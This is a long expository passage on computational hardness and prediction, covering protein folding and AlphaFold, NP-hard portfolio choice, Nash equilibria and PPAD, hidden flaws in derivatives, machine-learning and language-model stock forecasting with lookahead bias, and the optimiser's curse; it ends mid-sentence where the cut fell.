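A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The simplest model of folding, the HP model, places two kinds of amino acid, H (water-repelling) and P (water-attracting), on a grid. The best fold is the one with the most contacts between H's that are not neighbours along the chain. The chain HPPH has no such contact when it is straight and one when it bends into a square. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than $10^{66}$ folds on a cubic grid. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

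In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of natural proteins with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP14, a contest that used unpublished structures. A score of about 90 is comparable to the accuracy of laboratory methods. AlphaFold predicts the shapes that natural proteins take. It does not solve every instance or search for the fold with the lowest energy, so its accuracy does not contradict the computational hardness of protein folding.

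Natural selection has removed most of the hard instances of protein folding. A protein that folds slowly, or into several shapes at random, is usually useless to a cell and may harm it. The proteins that survive mostly fold within seconds or minutes, so a physical process already finds their shapes quickly. A chain whose best fold is extremely hard to find would be unlikely to reach that fold in a cell either. Some natural proteins, such as the serpins, function in a shape that is not their most stable one, so minimising energy exactly would predict the wrong shape for them.

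Evolution also provides information that the HP model leaves out. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. If one position has a positive charge and another a negative one, and both charges are reversed in related species, the two positions are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 takes many related sequences as input and can use such patterns. It also learned from about 170,000 known structures, and natural proteins reuse a limited number of overall folds.

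AlphaFold can also predict the structures of many artificial proteins well, but these proteins are not a random sample of chains. Designers aim for very stable shapes and often discard designs whose predicted structure does not match the intended one.

By CASP16, in 2024, predictors found the right overall fold for essentially every protein domain (a part that folds on its own). Errors remained in irregular regions and where a protein changes shape when it binds to another. Predictions are much less reliable for proteins that switch between two folds. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3, and found both folds for only 35% of those whose structures were probably in the training data. A similar number of predictions for seven proteins outside the training data found both folds for only one. AlphaFold's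 confidence scores tended to be higher for the wrong structures.

Drug design often requires predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules that were newer than the training data. Accuracy fell sharply when the molecule bound in a way unlike anything in that data. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of the forces that hold ATP there, but the models still placed ATP in the same position. They had apparently learned where ATP sits in proteins of this family but not the forces that keep it there. Related protein sequences also help less with a new drug, because the protein did not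 evolve to bind it.

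## Why market outcomes cannot be calculated and how much can be predicted

Natural selection has left cells with proteins whose shapes are fairly easy to predict, but competition between traders makes prices harder to predict, because people who find a pattern trade on it until little of it remains. An investor who wants the best sequence of trades faces a long calculation, lacks much of the relevant information, and has to account for how other traders will respond.

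### Choosing a portfolio when everything is known

In the easiest version of the problem, the investor knows the average return of each of 500 stocks, how much each one varies and how they move together. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed looking for the portfolio with the least risk for a given average return. Let $w_i$ be the share of the money in stock $i$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ the covariance of stocks $i$ and $j$, which measures how strongly they move together. The investor then minimises the variance

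$$\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \sigma_{ij}$$

Computers can solve this problem in polynomial time, even for thousands of stocks.

Fund managers often want to hold only a few of the available stocks, for reasons such as transaction costs and clients' preferences (Zhang, Leung and Aravkin, 2018, *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Cardinality-Constrained Portfolio Optimization*). There are about $1.4 \times 10^{48}$ ways to choose 30 stocks out of 500, and each choice needs its own weights. The problem is NP-hard, though a large count alone doesn't make a problem hard, as we saw with the cheapest cable network.

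The reason is that the covariances can encode the search for an independent set. Give every stock a variance of 4, and give two stocks a covariance of 1 if some network links them and 0 otherwise. These are valid covariances as long as no stock has more than four links. If the investor may hold at most $k$ stocks and no negative amounts, the variance is

$$4\sum_i w_i^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{\text{links } ij} w_i w_j$$

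The first term is at least $4/k$, with equality only for $k$ equal holdings. The second term is zero only if no two of the chosen stocks share a link. The variance can therefore be as low as $4/k$ exactly when the network contains $k$ points with no links between them. With three stocks, the minimum variance is 1.33 if none are linked and 1.54 if one pair is. A set of points with no links between them is called an independent set, and finding one of a given size is NP-hard even in networks with so few links. A fast method for every such portfolio problem would also solve this problem quickly.

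Exact solvers can handle many portfolio problems of realistic size. A review in *Markowitz-based cardinality constrained portfolio selection using Asexual Reproduction Optimization (ARO)* (2021) lists exact methods that handled up to 200, 500 and 3,897 assets. The largest figure comes from a 1996 study that used branch-and-bound with cutting planes. Difficulty depends on the data and the constraints as well as on size, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Ryan Cory-Wright wrote in 2022 that earlier exact methods had struggled beyond about 400 securities. Their own method, which runs on top of a commercial solver and adds a small penalty for concentrated holdings, found provably optimal portfolios from more than 3,000 securities.

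Heuristics also work well. Zhang and colleagues replaced the strict limit with a smoother problem, and their method found the best Markowitz portfolio in cases small enough to check by brute force. In larger cases, it found portfolios nearly as efficient as those without any limit. NP-hardness therefore rarely prevents a fund from choosing a good portfolio for a single period.

### Trading over many periods

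Trading costs connect one period's decision to the next. Suppose an investor expects a stock to rise by 0.3% this week and fall back the week after, and each trade costs 0.2%. Buying now and selling before the fall would lose 0.1%, because the two trades together cost 0.4%. An investor who counted only the cost of the purchase would wrongly expect a profit.

A Markov decision process can model the task, with the current holdings as part of the state. With 20 assets and ten possible holding levels for each, there are $10^{20}$ states. A computer that updated a billion states a second would need more than 3,000 years to update every state once, even if it considered only one trade in each. Comparing every possible trade could multiply the work by another $10^{20}$. The count also excludes prices, interest rates and news, which affect what the same holdings are worth.

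As with the factory's machines, some special cases are easy to solve. Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Pedersen showed in 2013 that if trading costs grow with the square of the trade's size and the investor penalises variance, a formula gives the best policy for any number of assets. The investor moves part of the way towards a target portfolio each day, and the target gives more weight to signals that last longer. The formula would no longer apply if there were fixed fees, a ban on negative holdings or a limit on the number of stocks. The investor would then have to use an approximation, such as a learned value function.

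### What more computing power would not supply

Even a computer that could finish the sweep would need probabilities for future returns, and these depend on many facts that are not in any public data. For example, two companies may be negotiating a merger in secret. Other events are unknown to everyone beforehand. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost a third of its value in 23 trading days in 2020, when Covid-19 spread. No one could have worked out the date of the pandemic from past prices.

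The investor's own orders also move prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), which tests language models as traders, includes this effect in the simulated cost of each order. One part of the cost is the stock's usual daily movement multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2%. An order four times as large costs an extra 0.4%, so the total extra cost is eight times as large. A strategy that is profitable with £1 million may therefore lose money with £1 billion.

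Other traders may also anticipate the order. Suppose a fund has to sell a large holding on Monday or Tuesday, and a fast trader can watch the market on only one of those days. If the trader watches on the day of the sale, the fund loses £10,000 on Monday or £20,000 on Tuesday, and the trader gains the same amount. If either always chose the same day, the other could exploit it. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, both choose Monday with probability 2/3. The fund then loses £6,667 on average whichever day it picks, and the trader gains that much on average whichever day it watches.

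This equilibrium can be calculated in a few lines of algebra, and linear programming quickly finds an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Most markets don't fit that description. An airline that buys oil contracts to protect against a price rise may benefit from the trade even if the seller also profits.

#### Computing a Nash equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose their actions at random. Because an equilibrium always exists, the problem of finding one belongs to the complexity class PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s, and is not described as NP-complete.

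A typical PPAD problem concerns a network of up to $2^n$ points joined by one-way arrows. A short program gives the point before and the point after any given one, and no point has more than one of each. Suppose you know a point with an arrow out but none in. If you follow the arrows from there, you can never return to a point you have visited, because that point would need one more arrow in than it has. The path must therefore end, but following it to the end may take about $2^n$ steps. PPAD contains every problem that reduces to finding such an end.

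Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in the mid-2000s that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. A polynomial-time algorithm that found an equilibrium of every game would therefore yield one for every problem in PPAD. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, because every problem in PPAD could be solvable in polynomial time even if P ≠ NP.

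Many problems that are hard in the worst case become easy after small random changes to their inputs, but finding an equilibrium of a two-player game does not. Shant Boodaghians and colleagues proved that it stays PPAD-hard, in a slightly weaker sense, even with substantial noise added to the payoffs.

No known general method can quickly calculate where traders' predictions of one another would settle, and the traders have the same difficulty as anyone trying to predict them. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if your laptop cannot find an equilibrium, the market cannot either. If so, an economist who assumes that the market is in equilibrium may be assuming the result of a calculation that nobody has done. A particular market can still be simple enough that its equilibrium is easy to find.

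Computing an equilibrium would be of limited help in predicting a market. A game can have several equilibria, and calculating any of them requires knowing what every trader wants and knows. In the fund example, the equilibrium is unique and fully known, but the trader who predicts "Monday" will still be wrong a third of the time.

### Flaws that a seller can hide in a derivative

Sometimes one side of a trade has created the difficult calculation. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on other assets or events. Arora, Barak and colleagues give an extreme example in *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*. The seller pays $1 million if the Dow Jones index in one year equals the first five digits of a factor of a certain 10,000-digit number. Even a buyer with a perfect forecast of the Dow would have to factor the number to work out a fair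 price.

No bank sells that contract, but the same difficulty can arise in more ordinary contracts. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora and colleagues consider a seller who knows which mortgages are bad and packages mortgages into many derivatives. Economists had argued that such packaging reduces the harm from the seller's private knowledge, because one bad mortgage hardly matters in a large pool. The paper shows that packaging can increase the harm if buyers have limited computing power.

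Suppose there are 10,000 mortgages, of which 100 are certain to default and the others default with probability 1/2. The seller creates 1,000 derivatives, each based on 100 mortgages, and uses every mortgage in ten of them. A derivative pays out if no more than 60 of its mortgages default. If the seller spreads the bad mortgages evenly, each derivative contains one and has about a 2% chance of failing to pay. The seller could instead put ten bad mortgages into each of 100 derivatives and none into the rest. The expected number of defaults in each of those 100 derivatives then rises from 50.5 to 55, and its chance of failing to pay rises to about 12%.

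The buyer may know how many mortgages are bad without knowing which ones. To detect the trick, the buyer has to find a group of derivatives that share unusually many of the same mortgages. This is a version of the densest subgraph problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the most tightly linked part of a network. There are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 derivatives out of 1,000. A statistical search might still find the pattern in an example this small, but the search gets harder as the pools get larger and the seller needs a smaller share of bad mortgages in each pool to change the derivative's payout.

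NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and this network is mostly random, so NP-hardness alone doesn't protect the seller. Arora and colleagues therefore also have to assume that finding a dense group hidden in a random network is hard. The result shows how a seller could cheat even buyers who have the right model of mortgage defaults, but not that banks did this before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Are markets efficient only if P = NP?

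A market is efficient, in the weak sense, if current prices already reflect everything that past prices reveal. No trading rule based only on past prices can then earn more than a fair reward for its risk. In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, Maymin (2010) argues that traders can quickly check whether a given rule would have made money in the past, but there are exponentially many rules to check. If finding a profitable one is NP-complete, traders can eliminate all the profitable patterns only if P = NP. Maymin also describes how to place linked orders so that an efficient market would have to solve an NP-complete problem to take the profit they offer. Since P probably does not equal NP, he concludes that markets are probably not efficient.

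The argument depends on an unusually strict definition of market efficiency. Economists often call a market efficient if nobody can profit from the available information after paying the costs of using it. Nobody can profit from a pattern that no one can find, so a market could be efficient in this sense even if P ≠ NP.

Maymin's argument has other weaknesses. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, not the patterns in actual prices, and even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow for traders to use. Checking a rule, which Maymin treats as easy, is often the hardest part of real forecasting, because a rule that made money in the past may have done so by luck. If someone tests a million worthless rules, about 25,000 will look profitable at the usual level of statistical significance.

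*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) combines Maymin's claim with a new one and concludes that no market can be both efficient and competitive (with prices close to the cost of production). All the objections to Maymin's claim also apply to this conclusion.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave a simpler reason for imperfect efficiency in 1980. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to collect any, and then prices could not reflect it. Some profit has to remain to cover the cost of research. Calculation costs money too, so some predictability should survive in prices, but only about enough to cover the cost of finding and exploiting it.

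### How much of a stock's return is predictable?

In the standard reference on this question, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu tried to predict the next month's return of almost 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. For each stock and month, they had 94 characteristics, such as its size and recent return. They combined each characteristic with eight measures of the state of the economy and added 74 industry labels, which gave 920 inputs. They trained the models on the first 18 years of data, used the next 12 to choose settings such as the strength of the penalties, and tested on the last 30, refitting the models every year with the data available by then.

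They measured success by the out-of-sample R²,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat r)^2}{\sum r^2}$$

where $r$ is a stock's actual return above the safe interest rate, $\hat r$ is the forecast, and the sums cover all stocks and months in the test period. A forecast of zero for every stock scores 0%, and perfect forecasts score 100%. Many studies compare forecasts with each stock's past average instead. For single stocks this average is so unreliable that it does much worse than zero, so using it would have raised the scores by about three percentage points.

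| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 920 inputs | −3.46% |
| Linear regression, three characteristics | 0.16% |
| Random forest (average of many decision trees) | 0.33% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33% |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 0.36% |

The best model had an R² of 0.4%, so it left 99.6% of the variation in returns unexplained. This R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and return. If both have bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, the forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time.

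Plain linear regression did worse with more inputs because it fitted the noise in them. Trees and neural networks did better because they could use interactions between inputs, such as a recent price rise mattering more for small companies. The most useful inputs were similar in every model: recent price trends, how easily a stock trades, and how much its price varies.

#### Why 0.4% can be worth having

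The value of such a forecast depends on how much an investor would earn without it. The Sharpe ratio $S$ is an asset's average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson considered an investor who divides money between one risky asset and a safe one, and who dislikes variance. Without a forecast, the average extra return is proportional to $S^2$. With a forecast, the investor holds more of the risky asset when the forecast is high, and the average becomes proportional to $(S^2 + R^2)/(1 - R^2)$. The proportional gain is

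$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2}$$

For the American stock market since 1871, they found a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, so its square, $S^2$, is about 1.2%. An R² of 0.4% raises the average extra return by about 35%. A forecast that explains almost none of the variation in monthly returns can help this much because the reward for holding shares is also small compared with monthly price movements.

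Part of the gain is compensation for extra risk, because the investor sometimes holds much more of the asset. The annual Sharpe ratio rises by less, from about 0.37 to 0.43. The formula also assumes no trading costs and unlimited borrowing. It still shows why an investor should be suspicious of a much higher R². With a monthly R² of 10%, the average extra return would be more than ten times as high as without the forecast, and other traders would almost certainly have taken such a profit already.

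A small forecasting advantage is worth more when an investor can apply it to many stocks, because some of the errors cancel out. Gu and colleagues ranked stocks by a neural network's forecasts, bought the top tenth and sold borrowed shares of the bottom tenth to profit if they fell. With larger companies weighted more heavily, this portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker later found that much of the profit from such strategies came from very small or financially distressed companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. A large fund can therefore earn only part of that profit, even though the forecasts do have statistical predictive power.

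### Do very large models predict returns better?

Gu and colleagues' networks had tens of thousands of parameters and millions of stock-months to learn from. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) predicted the return of the whole American market using up to 12,000 parameters fitted to only 12 months of returns. According to traditional statistics, a model with so many parameters and so little data should perform very poorly, but performance improved as they added parameters. They argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are.

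The model in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* starts with 15 predictors, such as interest rates and the ratio of dividends to prices. It forms thousands of random weighted sums of these predictors and takes the sine and cosine of each sum. A linear regression on these features produces the forecast. Since many sets of coefficients fit 12 months of data perfectly, the method chooses the set with the smallest coefficients, or adds a penalty on large ones. The working paper version attributes much of the gain to the models' ability to predict recessions.

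#### What the model does with 12 months of data

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers a less flattering explanation. With far more features than months, the forecast is just a weighted average of the 12 past returns. A month gets more weight if its predictors were similar to today's, and with thousands of random features the similarity is close to

$$e^{-2d^2}$$

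where $d$ is the distance between the two sets of predictors. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. Interest rates and dividend ratios change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The model therefore buys after the market has risen, a strategy called momentum. In turbulent times the predictors change faster and the distances grow, so the weights shrink and the strategy moves out of shares. This explains why it often sold before recessions without having learned to foresee them.

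Nagel tested this by altering the past returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have switched to selling after rises, but the actual model kept buying and lost money. In another test, he replaced the predictors with artificial ones that kept their slow movement and changing volatility but contained almost no information about returns, and performance hardly changed.

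Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain why the error can fall as a model grows even if there is nothing to learn. In a simplified setting with useless features, fitting them without a penalty adds an error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P/T - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the unavoidable noise, $P$ the number of features and $T$ the number of months, with $P$ larger than $T$. With twice as many features as months, the extra error is as large as the noise itself. With 1,000 times as many, it is about a thousandth of the noise. The larger model does better because its coefficients are closer to zero, which leaves a forecast close to the average of past returns.

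The same happened with real data. Guo and colleagues had the penalty selected automatically each month, and in almost half the months it was the largest one available. With that penalty, the 12,000 features could fit the data about as flexibly as one or two ordinary predictors. The table compares the annual Sharpe ratios of strategies that adjust their market holdings each month with the ratio from simply holding the market.

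| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Follow the average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, penalty of the size Kelly and colleagues preferred | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The large model and the 12-month average both beat the market before 1975 and did much worse afterwards. When Guo and colleagues paired the returns with predictors from other, randomly chosen periods, about two thirds of the resulting models had higher Sharpe ratios than the original.

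#### The reply and what remains of the claim

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) answered the critics who had published by then. They say that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings, and they distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from its effective complexity after shrinkage. Daniel Buncic had found that the advantage of larger models disappears if one first averages the forecasts from many random sets of features. Malamud and Kelly replied that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model. That is a fair answer to Buncic, but it doesn't explain why Nagel's model kept buying after rises in data where doing so lost money.

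The criticism is also compatible with the original theorem, which shows that a larger model can predict better if the features contain a signal. The critics' tests suggest that 12 months of data is too little to learn such a signal, if one exists, but they don't prove that the market is unpredictable.

The case for large models is stronger when they compare thousands of stocks, because each month then supplies thousands of examples. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) fitted very large models of this kind to 180 months of data. Models that selected a few of the candidate features kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but they outperformed models that used all the features only when there were more than 1,000 candidates per month of data. Nagel warns that part of his explanation also applies to such comparisons when the training period is short. The number of independent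 observations is therefore a better guide than the number of parameters to whether a larger model will help.

### Language models as traders

A language model can process company news and may have learned a great deal about business, which could give it information that numerical predictors miss. Since 2023 many researchers have tested such models as investors, usually in a backtest, a simulation on past prices. Many backtests have shown returns above the market's.

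#### Returns without stock-picking skill

In *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ten language models traded large Chinese shares in a simulation from January 2024 to April 2026. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports that the best model earned 85.3% and the worst lost 24.2%, while the index returned 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues separated out how much of each return came from the rise of the whole market and how much came from a preference for some type of share, such as volatile ones. The rest reflected the choice of particular shares, and it was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine. The models saw only price data, however, so the test didn't show whether they could use news.

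Wang gave six language models news as well as prices. They traded 56 large American companies once a week in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. To separate skill from market movements, Wang fitted each portfolio's daily returns to

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 Z_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 U_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $M$, $Z$, $G$ and $U$ are the returns from holding the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the average return that these holdings don't explain. Across 91 runs, none had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run the four factors accounted for 78% of the return.

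One year is too short to detect a modest alpha, though. If the unexplained part of a portfolio's return has a standard deviation of 10% a year, an alpha of 3% takes about 44 years to reach the usual significance level. Wang therefore also compared individual decisions with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The models' average rank was 54 out of 100, where 50 means no skill, and Wang found no reliable advantage over chance. The models bought the stocks with the most positive news, but two of them earned just as much without any headlines. None of the six was among the strongest models available in November 2026, so stronger models might do better.

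Tests on other kinds of trading have had similarly poor results. In *LiveOption* (2026), language models traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price, and their typical return was negative in every task. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a contest with simulated money at live prices from November 2025, so the models could not have known future prices. Models that could explain financial concepts well often failed to trade profitably.

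*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Its system's practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but it also had larger temporary losses than the fund. The account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' advice, so the result is little evidence of whether language models can trade. Less than six months of one strategy is also too short a period to separate skill from luck.

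Language models may be more useful for other parts of an investor's work. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reports that their progress in mathematics could make them helpful in financial research. They also follow instructions well. In Wang's tests, adding a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut the share of one model's portfolio held in stocks by about 30 percentage points and its largest loss by 9.4 points.

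#### Models that remember the test period

When a language model is backtested, its training data may include the outcomes it is asked to predict, a problem that older forecasting methods avoid. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses the example of a government loan to Kodak. Text from the following days reports both the loan and the jump in Kodak's share price. A model trained on that text can "predict" the jump from the announcement without any insight into the company.

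Wang measured such memory by asking a model, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. Zhu and colleagues tested how memory affects trading by giving a model only numbers and a company's stock-exchange code. The model described the company as a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more. When they hid the code and left the numbers unchanged, it made no trades in any of the 25 trials.

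One remedy is to train models only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this and used the models to judge whether news was good or bad for a company. Buying stocks with good news and selling those with bad news earned an average of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. Allowing the model to learn from later text raised these figures to 33.0 and 3.65, so leakage inflated the result, but most of the signal remained without it.

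Future information can leak into a backtest through timing as well as through the model's memory. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. is treated as available for a trade at the 4 p.m. close. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 6.7 with correct publication times and trades at the next opening price. Choosing stocks with hindsight can also inflate results. Wang's 56 companies, chosen because they are large today, returned 40.1% in 2020 when held in equal amounts, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

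#### Costs and the decay of a signal

The returns from a real signal must also exceed the cost of trading on it. Zhu and colleagues charged 5 basis points for each purchase and 15 for each sale. At those rates, a fund that replaced its whole portfolio on each of 240 trading days would pay 48% of its value a year. If the *DatedGPT* signal needs daily trading, buying and selling both the good-news and the bad-news stocks at 5 basis points a trade would cost 20 of the 28.3 basis points.

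In Wang's data for 2026, an investor who waited an hour after a headline could no longer earn a measurable profit from it. The findings of *DatedGPT* and Wang on news may therefore both be correct, because a language model can identify good news in a headline, but the share prices of large companies usually reflect it before a weekly trader acts.

Signals also weaken as more people use them. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of stock returns. Average profits were 26% lower after the original researchers' data ended and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the patterns had been luck, and the further drop suggests that investors had read the research and traded on it. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found a similar decline in profits from ChatGPT's news signals as the use of language models spread. Investors should therefore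 expect to earn less from a signal than its backtest shows, even if the backtest contains no leaks.

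## How optimisation magnifies the errors of a prediction

An investor who backtests many trading signals and keeps the best one will probably be disappointed, because part of its result was luck. The same thing happens whenever someone estimates the value of many options, such as delivery routes or answers from a language model, and picks the one with the highest estimate.

### The optimiser's curse

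James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, a manager compares options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The manager picks the option with the highest estimate and receives 0, so the disappointment equals the whole estimate.

Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one estimate is below $v$. If the errors are independent, all $n$ estimates are below $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. With bell-shaped errors, a single estimate has a 99.93% chance of being below 3.2, but 1,000 estimates are all below 3.2 only about half the time. On average, the highest estimate therefore rises with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

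| Number of options | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the errors have a standard deviation of £10,000, a manager who picks the best of 100 such options should expect to receive about £25,000 less than the estimate.

The options need not be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

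$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

because $\mu_b$ is the highest true value and $V_c$ the highest estimate. The right-hand side is zero on average, since each estimate is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left is at least zero on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more, but less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because they had made a mistake in a simulation of three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the average disappointment is 0.54 according to their 2007 correction, not 0.22. In that case, the manager picks the best option 73% of the time. Errors that all the options share do less harm. If every plan for an oil field depends on the same estimate of how much oil there is, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers the estimated values of all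 the plans together and favours none of them.

Overestimating the winner is a different mistake from picking the wrong one. Suppose a company picks a web page that it estimates will earn £13,000 but that really earns £8,000, when the best page would have earned £10,000. The company overestimated its choice by £5,000 but lost only £2,000 by choosing badly. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, tested corrections for both mistakes in simulated experiments. They found that taking the highest uncorrected estimate was the best way to choose a page, while corrections were more useful for forecasting what the chosen page would earn, especially when the pages were similar.

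### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand about options of that kind. Suppose their true values have an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. One can move an estimate $V$ towards the average by using

$$m + k\,(V - m)$$

with $k$ between 0 and 1. A small $k$ removes most of the error but also most of the real difference between the option and the average. The expected squared error of the new estimate is

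$$(1-k)^2\tau^2 + k^2\sigma^2$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If real differences and errors are equally large, $k$ is 1/2, and an option that looks £20,000 better than average should count as £10,000 better. If all the options are truly worth the same, as in the manager's example, $k$ is 0 and the disappointment disappears. With bell-shaped distributions, the shrunk estimate equals the average true value of all options with the same original estimate. Picking the option with the highest shrunk estimate therefore causes no disappointment on average if $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are right.

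When every estimate is equally reliable, shrinking them does not change their order, so the manager makes the same choice but expects less from it. Shrinking can change the choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each of their labels adds the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the number of coins, and the highest of these labels is 60.

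Shrinkage would have led to the right choice here. The nine labels average 48.6, with a variance of 71.5. The dice alone account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So $k$ is 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the certain 50.

Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this calculation would come from. A company that runs thousands of experiments can estimate them from past results, but someone facing an unfamiliar decision often has to guess. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that even with plenty of past data, the result can depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Their method, developed at Meta for online experiments, reduces this dependence by adjusting the amount of shrinkage for each experiment.

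### When a model checks its own recommendations

So far the estimates have been right on average, but a trained model can be systematically wrong about certain options. Governments have used such models to match refugees with cities. A model predicts each person's chance of finding work in each city, and an optimiser then looks for the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published studies estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%, but they also used predictive models to calculate those gains.

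In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) repeated the procedure on simulated refugees for whom no assignment could do better than a random one. The estimated gains were still about 60%. Training a second model on separate data to evaluate the assignment did not solve the problem. Such models avoid overfitting by pulling their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, so two models can make similar mistakes about the same people and cities. High accuracy on past placements doesn't help either, because the optimiser chooses placements that differ from those in the data.

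A safer check uses real outcomes from past random placements instead of predictions. Suppose each refugee had an equal chance of going to either of two cities. An analyst can look only at the people who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and count each of them twice to make up for the others. With 50 cities, only about one person in 50 would match, so the result would be much less precise. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, all but two relied on a model's predictions instead.

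The refugee programmes may still work. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original research teams produced new estimates without a predictive model and found gains.

### Optimised portfolios and equal weights

Small errors are especially damaging when an optimiser can make large bets on them. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared Markowitz's method and its refinements with a simple rule that puts an equal share of the money in each asset. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), illustrates the problem with two assets that each have an average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and whose returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each.

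Now suppose the investor estimates the return of one asset at 9%. If these are returns above the safe interest rate, Markowitz's weights are proportional to

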